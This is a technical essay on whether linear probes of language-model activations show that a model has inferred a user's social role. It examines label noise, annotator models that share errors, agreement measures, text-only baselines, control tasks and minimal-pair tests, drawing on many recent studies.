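The tolerance for random flips follows from a short equation in van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the writer of text $x$ is a student, and let $\rho$ be the probability that a label is flipped, which is the same for every text. The probability that the text carries the label "student" is then

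$$\tilde{q}(x) = (1 - 2\rho)\,q(x) + \rho$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde{q}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\rho)\left(q(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, the factor $1 - 2\rho$ is positive, so $\tilde{q}(x)$ is above one half exactly when $q(x)$ is. The flips therefore make the labels less certain without changing which label is more likely. With 30% flips, for example, a text that has a 90% chance of coming from a student has a 66% chance of being labelled "student", and a text that has a 20% chance of coming from a student has a 38% chance of getting that label.

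The tolerance for wrong labels grows with the number of roles, because the right label only has to be more common than each wrong label. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit at $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. With five roles, up to 80% of the labels could be wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that with 1,000 classes, accuracy would drop only when more than 99.9% of the labels were wrong.

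These results describe the best possible classifier, and a real probe may fall short of it. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that one standard guarantee assumes unlimited data and a symmetric loss function, meaning one whose penalties for a given prediction add up to the same total over all possible labels. The loss used in logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, is not symmetric. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that, for some data that a straight line separates perfectly, randomly flipping any amount of the labels can reduce a linear classifier of this kind to guessing.

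Random flips have simple remedies. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that strong L2 regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, makes most standard methods robust to them. One can also average the activations for each role and classify new conversations by the difference between the averages. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that random flips below 50% leave such a classifier's decisions unchanged, because they shrink the difference between the averages without altering its direction. But neither remedy would identify the 300 students whom the annotator called developers, since nothing in the labels distinguishes them from real developers.

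Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, compared the two kinds of error in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known labels from five classes, then corrupted the labels as a careless or biased human annotator might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. They repeated this with many amounts of error and several strengths of relationship between the items' features and their true labels.

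When the label errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong. When the simulated annotator instead overused the rarest of the five labels often enough, the network learned that bias too, and its score against the corrupted labels overstated its accuracy.

Researchers usually guard against bad labels by measuring how far two annotators agree beyond chance, often with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Many treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable. In the simulation, inflated scores appeared with kappa in the tolerable range when the real relationship was moderate or strong, and sometimes with kappa above 0.8 when it was weak. Real labels contain both random and systematic errors, so I would not read these thresholds as exact. Still, a high kappa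 doesn't guarantee that a classifier's score isn't inflated.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are statistically related. If one annotator tends to choose "developer" where the other chooses "student", the disagreement has a pattern that a probe could learn. They warn that the test can miss patterns. If both annotators are models that label everyone a developer, the test will miss the error in the code example because there will be no disagreements to examine.

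An annotator model's errors are probably more systematic than random, because the same model applies the same instructions to every conversation. Running it twice and comparing the labels would reveal only its random errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about people who rate chatbot replies. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent ratings, but of the wrong quality. In the same way, an annotator model that takes "expert" to mean "uses technical terms" could consistently mislabel well-read patients as experts. Human labels can also have systematic errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings were systematic.

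### What agreement is enough for

Agreement shows that the subject model's activations carry enough information to reproduce a capable annotator model's labels, at least on conversations like those in the test. That may be all a researcher needs. Suppose a company uses a large annotator model to decide which customer messages come from tradespeople, and is satisfied with its decisions. If a probe on a smaller model agrees with the annotator 95% of the time, the company can use the probe for most messages and save money. The company is making no claim about what the smaller model believes, so there is no circularity.

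Researchers have used probes in this way for judgments other than roles. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses them to extend preference labels to more data, which can then be used to fine-tune a model. It also describes earlier work that proposed replacing judge models with probes. Someone still has to decide whether the original labels are good enough, because the probe will spread any systematic errors in them.

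Chen and colleagues also wanted to show users a dashboard of what a chatbot had apparently assumed about them, and to study how people reacted. They said they did not expect a perfectly reliable internal model, and compared their prototype to early fuel gauges in cars, which fluctuated wildly but still showed drivers whether there was any fuel left. I find this reasonable for a study of dashboards. However, users have no way to check what the chatbot assumed, whereas drivers learn whether the gauge was roughly right when the car runs out of fuel.

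Low agreement can have several causes. The activations at the chosen layer may lack the information, the probe may be too simple to extract it, or the labels may be noisy. In the example with random flips, a perfect probe agreed with only 70% of the labels, so a researcher could easily have discarded it.

### Labels from another model family

A common reply to the charge of circularity is that the labels are independent evidence about the subject model if the annotator comes from a different model family. For example, GPT might label the conversations while the probe reads Llama's activations.

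A probe depends on its labels even when the model that wrote them is independent of the model being probed. If GPT and Llama had nothing in common, a probe trained on GPT's labels could still learn GPT's mistakes, such as labeling a nurse who uses prescription shorthand as a doctor, even if Llama never made those mistakes.

A second annotator can help if the probe never trains on its labels. For example, a researcher could train the probe on GPT's labels and test it on Gemini's. Suppose Gemini is right 90% of the time, and the probe agrees with it 82% of the time. If the errors of the two are independent, the agreement is $A = aT + (1-a)(1-T)$, and solving for $T$ gives

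$$T = \frac{A + a - 1}{2a - 1} = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90$$

If the probe's errors were independent of Gemini's, the probe would be more accurate than the raw agreement suggests, because Gemini's label is wrong in some of the disagreements. Without that assumption, the limits derived earlier only place the probe's accuracy between 0.72 and 0.92. If the probe shares at least half of Gemini's errors, its accuracy is at most 0.82. In that case, assuming independence overstates its accuracy by at least eight percentage points.

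The independence assumption seems doubtful for GPT and Gemini. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* calls independence reasonable if, for example, the two tests "work by different mechanisms", as a blood test and an X-ray might. GPT and Gemini label the same text, and could easily have learned the same stereotype of how a nurse writes.

Even a moderate correlation between errors can mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test detects 80% of true cases, and the reference test detects half of them and never gives a false alarm. Comparing the two tests gives the correct figure of 80% if they err independently, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease. Similarly, a study could overestimate how many nurses a probe can find if the probe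 and the second annotator both tend to recognise only those who write like nurses.

Using a different model family is still better than using the same one if it reduces the number of shared errors. Measuring that reduction requires conversations in which the speaker's role is known from a source other than a model.

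## Errors that language models share

Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations with recorded roles, and two annotator models each assign one of four roles to every speaker. Each annotator is right 80 times. If their errors are independent, the second annotator will be wrong on about a fifth of the 20 conversations that the first gets wrong, so both will be wrong on about four and both will be right on about 64. They will choose the same wrong role on about one of those four, so they will agree on about 65 conversations.

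Now suppose that both are wrong on 14 conversations and choose the same wrong role on 11 of those:

| Conversations out of 100 | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 74 |
| Only one right | 32 | 12 |
| Both wrong, same role | 1.3 | 11 |
| Both wrong, different roles | 2.7 | 3 |
| Total agreement | 65.3 | 85 |

Each annotator still makes 20 errors, but someone without the recorded roles would see only that agreement had risen from 65 to 85, and might think the labels had improved.

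### Measuring the overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on items that both get wrong. In the example, they do so on 11 of 14 items, or 79%, where random choice among the three wrong roles would give 33%. The measure ignores how often both models are wrong. Two models that were both wrong on only four conversations, and gave the same wrong role on three, would score 75% although they share few errors.

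Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes both things into account. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. If each model gives a single answer and every item has $K$ possible answers, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{K-1}$$

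where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.85 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653, so $\kappa$ is 0.57. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. Two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between "nurse" and "doctor" then count as half in agreement, instead of as opposites.

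CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. This makes sense for exam questions, whose options can appear in any order, but an annotator that mislabels a nurse is more likely to choose "doctor" than "customer". Two independent annotators would therefore choose the same wrong role more often than the formula predicts.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a baseline that allows for such habits. It predicts how often a model would repeat a given error by chance from how often the model gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same correct label. For roles, this would be how often the annotator calls other nurses doctors. However, the baseline can hide a shared error. If two annotators call every nurse a doctor, they repeat each other's errors 100% of the time, but the baseline is also 100%, so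 the excess over the baseline is zero. Researchers should report the raw rate of repeated errors as well as the excess.

All these measures need correct labels from outside the models, at least for a sample.

### How often models err together

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two large sets of exam questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

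These results suggest that choosing an annotator from another company does little to avoid shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised the rate of shared errors by only two percentage points on the first set of models and seven on the second, after allowing for accuracy and, on the larger set, for architecture. Most of the overlap therefore did not depend on sharing a company. The errors of more accurate models also coincided more often, even across companies. A better annotator should make fewer errors, but other good models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

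Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to role labelling because it involves judging a person. They compared the models' ratings with their own, and for two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation, because if a person scores a résumé too low, every model will appear to score it too high.

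Forecasts show even stronger correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, taken from earlier research. If $n$ forecasters make errors of the same average size with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

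$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters would. With the models' mean correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that errors become more similar as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups.

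They also had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge that scores steered replies could also favour a subject model that makes the same mistakes it does.

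Models with different designs may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch studied two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. In that respect they resemble a probe more than a chatbot. The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 per model, and compared them with the verdicts of three chatbots on the same items: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The chatbots repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 87%, compared with 50% and 48% under the baseline.

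The chatbots repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident. Keeping only an annotator's confident labels could therefore concentrate the shared errors. However, many of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items about which the raters disagreed.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three people and five models read 3,969 pairs of a prompt and a user attribute, such as "user is a Java developer", and decide whether the attribute should affect the reply. Each person marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between models and people. A researcher who used only models would have found the highest agreement and seen no sign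 that people judged differently. The gap may not be as large for role labels, because the study tested whether an attribute mattered to a prompt, not whether it was true of the user.

### Replacing the rater in a circular study

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested whether using a rater from another company removes circularity. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5, and then rated them itself. GPT-4o and a method that uses no chatbot also rated the answers. The method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of five sample statements.

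| Rater | Matched the intended rating | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embedding method | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Replacing Claude with GPT-4o hardly changed the variance of the errors, and both chatbots tended to rate the answers too low. Vera Pichardo, who added the GPT-4o comparison after preregistering the rest of the experiment, concludes that language models generally make errors with little variance when used as raters. But a small variance is not a fault in itself, since accurate raters usually have less variable errors and the chatbots were much more accurate than the embedding method.

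The overlap between the two chatbots is more worrying. They gave the same rating to 86% of the answers, but matched the intended rating on only 73% and 75%. Let $b$ be the share of answers on which both missed the intended rating. Both matched it on $0.73 + 0.75 - 1 + b = 0.48 + b$, so they agreed on at most $0.48 + 2b$. Since they agreed on 0.86, $b$ is at least 0.19. If their errors were independent, $b$ would be only about 0.07.

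The raters may have been right about some of these. Claude may have written answers that sounded like a 3 when it was told to write a 4, which would make the intended rating the wrong label. A generated conversation can be mislabeled in the same way if the generator model portrays its assigned role badly.

Reference labels can be wrong in ordinary tests too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer. For six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. If every model annotator disagrees with a human role label, someone should reread the conversation before counting the disagreement as a shared error.

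### Possible causes

Many researchers suspect that models make similar errors because they learned from much of the same text. This is plausible but hard to test, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Rao and Callison-Burch could not rule it out for Jev or the chatbots, whose training data are not public. Models could also come to share errors through training labels. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the chatbots in the study, to label artificial examples. A model trained on such labels may pick up the labeller's errors, but the published files do not include the number of examples.

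In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training matters. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. Changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. These findings are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

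Shared stereotypes are the most obvious explanation for errors about social roles, but the studies above did not test it. Zhang and colleagues give examples of what such errors could look like. They had Llama-3.3-70B infer attributes of users from conversations, and GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 cases that human readers found doubtful. It classified 54% as overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French, and another 16% as mistaking the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as work experience in a fictional cover letter. Other models might well make the same inferences, but the study used only Llama to infer attributes.

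A direct test for roles would replace "qds" with "four times a day" in messages from known nurses. If several annotators then all stopped answering "doctor", the abbreviation would be a cause of their shared error.

### Changing the prompt

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested whether changing the prompt removes a bias that language-model annotators may share from training. Kotte looked for *social-desirability bias*, a preference for answers that seem socially acceptable over accurate ones, in three small models labelling six sets of tweets. One prompt only stated the task. The others added a warning about safety and fairness, described the model as a labelling function, or let the model reason before answering.

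The table gives the percentage of 280 tweets that each model labelled as opposing abortion. The correct figure, according to the dataset's own labels, was 67.5%.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety warning | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Labelling function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning first | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Every figure is too low. Letting the model reason first helped Mistral but hurt Qwen2.5, while the safety warning hurt Mistral and helped Qwen2.5. Kotte found no prompt that corrected the errors across models. A model that labels social roles might similarly avoid labels that seem presumptuous, such as "novice", whatever the prompt.

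On hate speech, the models erred in different directions. With the plain prompt, Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets as hateful and Qwen2.5 labelled 53%. Zephyr missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, but these errors cancelled out, so the share of tweets it labelled hateful, 43%, was correct. A role annotator could likewise produce the right number of "nurse" labels while mislabelling many individuals. The three models differ in their base model, data and later training, so we can't tell from Kotte's comparison which of these caused the biases.

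A prompt can also change how readily a model flags errors without making it better at the task. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to find unsupported user attributes, it caught 48% of them. With a prompt that explained the common mistakes, it caught 97% but also rejected many more supported attributes, and its overall accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

### What a panel can repair

Researchers often combine several annotators by taking the majority label. If three annotators are each right on 80% of conversations and err independently, the majority is right on 89.6%, and adding more such annotators would bring this closer to 100%. But if the same 14% of conversations mislead all three, and each errs alone on a separate 6%, the majority is right on 86%. Adding more annotators who are misled by the same 14% would not raise this figure.

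Majority voting can't correct a bias as strong as the one in Kotte's abortion data. With the plain prompt, the three models together cast about 116 "against" votes per 100 tweets. A tweet needs at least two of these votes to be labeled "against", so a majority vote could give that label to at most 58% of the tweets, well below the correct 67.5%.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger panel of fourteen models, which checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. People labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it as valid or invalid. Most of the checkers recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. All fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (a figure caption puts it at about 29%). This doesn't by itself prove that their errors were linked. Fourteen independent checkers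 that each missed 80% of invalid comments would all miss the same comment only 4% of the time, but if each missed 90%, the figure would be 23%. Whether or not the errors were linked, no vote could catch those comments, because none of the models flagged them.

The results depended on the rule for combining votes. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid comments, whereas rejecting any comment that at least four models objected to caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested panels and found that the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than the verdict of the best single judge.

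Panels are more useful for finding doubtful labels. In the example at the start of this section, the two annotators with shared errors disagree on 15 conversations. If a person reads those 15 and labels them correctly, 11 of the 100 labels will still be wrong. If the annotators' errors were independent, the person would have to read about 35 conversations, but only about one wrong label would remain.

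Those 11 errors are also the most troublesome for a probe study, because the subject model may well share them. People can find these errors only by reading some of the conversations on which the annotators agree.

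## How much of a role label is already in the wording

A classifier that only counts words can learn to associate "qds" with the label "doctor". If an annotator model mistakenly labels speakers as doctors because they use "qds", the classifier would match those labels without any access to the subject model. If a probe does no better than this classifier, its accuracy is little evidence that the subject model has inferred who is speaking.

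### The text-only baseline

The accuracy of such a classifier is the *text-only baseline*. A researcher can compute it in four steps:

1. Split each conversation into *n-grams*, which are short runs of words or characters. For example, "1 g qds" contains the word pairs "1 g" and "g qds", and character runs such as "qd" and "ds".
2. Turn each conversation into a list of numbers, one per n-gram. Each number is how often the n-gram occurs in that conversation, weighted down if most other conversations contain it too. This weighting, called TF-IDF, makes "qds" count for much more than "the".
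3. Train a logistic regression on these lists, using the same labels and training conversations as the probe.
4. Score it on the probe's test conversations.

Most probes are also logistic regressions, so the two classifiers differ only in their input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes such a baseline for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The researchers tried single words, words with word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, and kept the most accurate version. Length is worth including for roles because a generator model may write longer messages for novices.

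Garg proposes to read a probe's score against two reference points:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, which here is the score of the text-only baseline. The ceiling is the best score any method could reach from the full input, and the *headroom* is the gap between the two. If $U$ is 0, the probe does no better than the text-only baseline, and if $U$ is 1, it reaches the ceiling. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for most published language-model probes, so he set it to 1, which can only lower a positive $U$.

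Similar probes can have very different values of $U$. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes identified which of six levels of thinking a question required with 90% accuracy, while word counts reached 73%. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.63. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6%, far above the 10% expected by chance, but $U$ is only 0.20 because word counts scored 54.6%.

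The floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher allows. Garg shows this with probes on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probes predict whether a square is black, white or empty. A floor based on the square's position and the move number reaches an accuracy of 0.62. Adding information about the last few moves raises it to 0.66, and adding which player placed each disc raises it to 0.80. A linear probe with 0.74 accuracy beats the first two floors but not the third. For social roles, using all the user's words would give a stronger floor than the weak one that topic words alone would give.

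A probe that outperforms a text-only baseline may still be detecting information in the wording. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes with TF-IDF classifiers, which use weighted word counts, for detecting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. The probes had a higher AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one, by 0.01–0.03 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03–0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this lead to structure "not recoverable from text alone". But the lead shows only that word counts missed something, and a better text classifier might recover it, since a model computes its activations from text.

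When the floor is close to 1, $U$ becomes unstable. With a ceiling of 1, the formula can be rewritten as

$$U = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{probe}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

which is one minus the ratio of the probe's errors to the text classifier's errors. Suppose that, on 800 test conversations, the probe makes 14 errors and the text classifier makes 16. Then $U$ is 0.13. If the text classifier happened to make 12 errors on a different sample, $U$ would be −0.17, and if it made 20, $U$ would be 0.30. A handful of conversations would decide whether the probe seemed to add anything.

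### The user-attribute probes reanalysed

In October 2026, Garg computed the floor for Chen and colleagues' probes, using the conversations that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written for the researchers. His classifier used single words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Chance | Published probe | Wording alone (95% interval) | Wording of the user's turns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
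| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 |

Every probe's score lies within the interval for wording alone. The user's turns predict the labels about as well as the whole conversation, so the cues are in the generated user's text. The values of $U$ are 0.11, 0.27, −0.24 and 0.14, but Garg relies on the raw scores because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08.

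The result also helps explain why the probes matched the assigned labels more often than GPT-4 did. A word counter does as well as the probes, with no information about people beyond what is in its training examples.

The generators had instructions to make the user's attribute show, so the wording reveals the label by design. Garg therefore concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that Llama-2-Chat represents the user's attributes. Testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

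A probe that scores the same as the word counter may still rely on different cues. A researcher could train a third classifier on word counts and activations together, a method called *conditional probing*. If it did better than word counts alone, the activations would be adding something. Garg tried this on Othello-GPT and found that activations added nothing to the disc placements for the black-or-white labels. Garg did not try it on the user attributes.

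A probe's direction can still be useful when its accuracy is low. The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on the end of the user's message all scored below the floor, yet steering with them changed the replies as intended on 93–100% of the test questions, compared with 80–93% for the more accurate probes. The floor helps us interpret only a probe's accuracy, and the steering figures have their own problems because GPT-4 judged the replies.

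### Why accuracy rises with depth

Chen and colleagues took the rise in accuracy with depth as evidence that their probes did more than read the raw text. This evidence is weak because they read the activations at the last token of a phrase they had added, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and that token is the same in every conversation.

Before the first layer, the token's activation is identical for all users, so a probe can do no better than guessing. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens. This will raise the probe's accuracy, even if the information is only a count of words that hint at the role.

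*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes could recover the input token from its own activation. The probes did best in the earliest layers, but their performance did not decline steadily with depth, and the paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

Comparing the best layer with the text-only baseline is more useful. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe on the initial token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as word counts. The probe on layer 11 scored 63.6%. Because that probe beat word counts, it is better evidence that the network had computed something than the results from Chen and colleagues' study, where the best layers only matched the baseline.

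### Random labels

Another way to test a probe is to give it labels that carry no meaning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

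A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer. This is another reason not to infer much from differences in accuracy across layers.

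Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to the control task that gives words random tags. The best model for such tags simply memorises them, so the task can be trivial and quite unlike natural language.

Role labels usually apply to a whole turn or conversation, so researchers can't copy the word-level task directly. The simplest substitute is to shuffle the training labels. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, about chance. But predictions from word counts scored 54.6% in the same study, so a probe can score at chance with shuffled labels and still rely largely on wording when trained on the real ones.

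A better control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

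For social roles, the suspected shortcut is often the topic. Suppose nurses send 90% of the medication questions in a dataset and 10% of the diet questions. A probe that recognises only the topic will be right 90% of the time. If the researcher shuffles the labels within each topic, those proportions stay the same, so a control probe can also reach 90% and the first probe's selectivity is zero. An ordinary shuffle across topics would remove the shortcut and make the first probe look much better.

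### Changing the text between training and testing

Researchers can also train on text from one source and test on text from another, as Garg did when he trained his word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. The released data include no education conversations by Llama-2-Chat.

| Attribute | Trained and tested on GPT-3.5 | Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
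|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Garg infers from the last column that part of the cue is the generator's style. This seems right for age and socioeconomic status, but the gender scores seem to have another explanation. A classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reaches only 0.77, so changing the generator barely lowers the score. Llama-2-Chat apparently wrote conversations in which gender was harder to detect. Without the middle column, a reader could mistake the low gender score for a failure to transfer.

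All three transfer scores are also far above chance, so the two generators must portray these groups in similar words, whether because real people talk that way or because the models share stereotypes. Testing on a second generator controls for wording peculiar to the first, but not for wording the two share.

Nobody has published scores for Chen and colleagues' probes when they are trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. If a probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored 0.97 on Llama-2-Chat's, where a classifier using only the wording scores 0.76 to 0.90, that would be much stronger evidence than the original result. Garg made a similar comparison in his reanalysis of probes for true and false statements. Within two datasets of number comparisons, a word classifier predicts the truth of a statement with 97–99% accuracy. When he trained it on those datasets and tested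 it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance, while the published probes still reached 97%.

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) changed the type of cue between training and testing. They trained probes on 2,500 artificial prompts in which users state their gender, race and class. Each prompt also describes someone else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the word "rich" alone doesn't determine the label. They then tested the probes on prompts that gave only a name or a job.

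In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. Across 50 occupations, the probe's readings in the three larger models had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job. A word counter trained on "I'm a woman" would have no basis for classifying "Connor" or "plumber", so the connection between these words and gender must come from the models.

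"Nurse" may activate the direction for "woman" because the two words often occur together, whether or not the nurse is the user, so that connection may not reflect a belief about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the probes could tell users from other people when the prompt described both, and the probes still did well. But their tests with names and jobs used first-person prompts, so they don't show how "my neighbour is a nurse" would affect the probes' output.

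All these prompts were also artificial. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on explicit cues did badly on text without planted cues, including real conversations. Success on a short sentence with one indirect cue may not carry over to a long conversation with many.

### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two messages that differ in one feature. A 2026 experiment used 520 pairs, based on 48 neutral messages, to test which edits moved the readings of user-attribute probes on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding an emoji moved the gender probe by an average of 0.62 in log-odds, compared with 0.035 for a random edit, and changed the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. The pattern was similar in three other models.

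These edits show what a probe responds to, but a text-only classifier could respond to the same emoji. A language model also helped prepare the pairs, so what counts as slang or complex grammar in them may depend partly on that model.

The probe's default also affects how large an edit's effect appears. A neutral message scored 0.94 for "male", "dad of three" scored 0.996, and "mum of three" scored about 0.5. Both phrases moved the reading by about 2.75 on the log-odds scale, although the score changed far more for "mum of three". Researchers should therefore compare edits on the log-odds scale instead of counting how many predictions change.

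### How generated users differ from real ones

If one model writes all the conversations, its writing habits help a probe separate roles only when they vary with the role. The probe may lose this help on conversations with real people.

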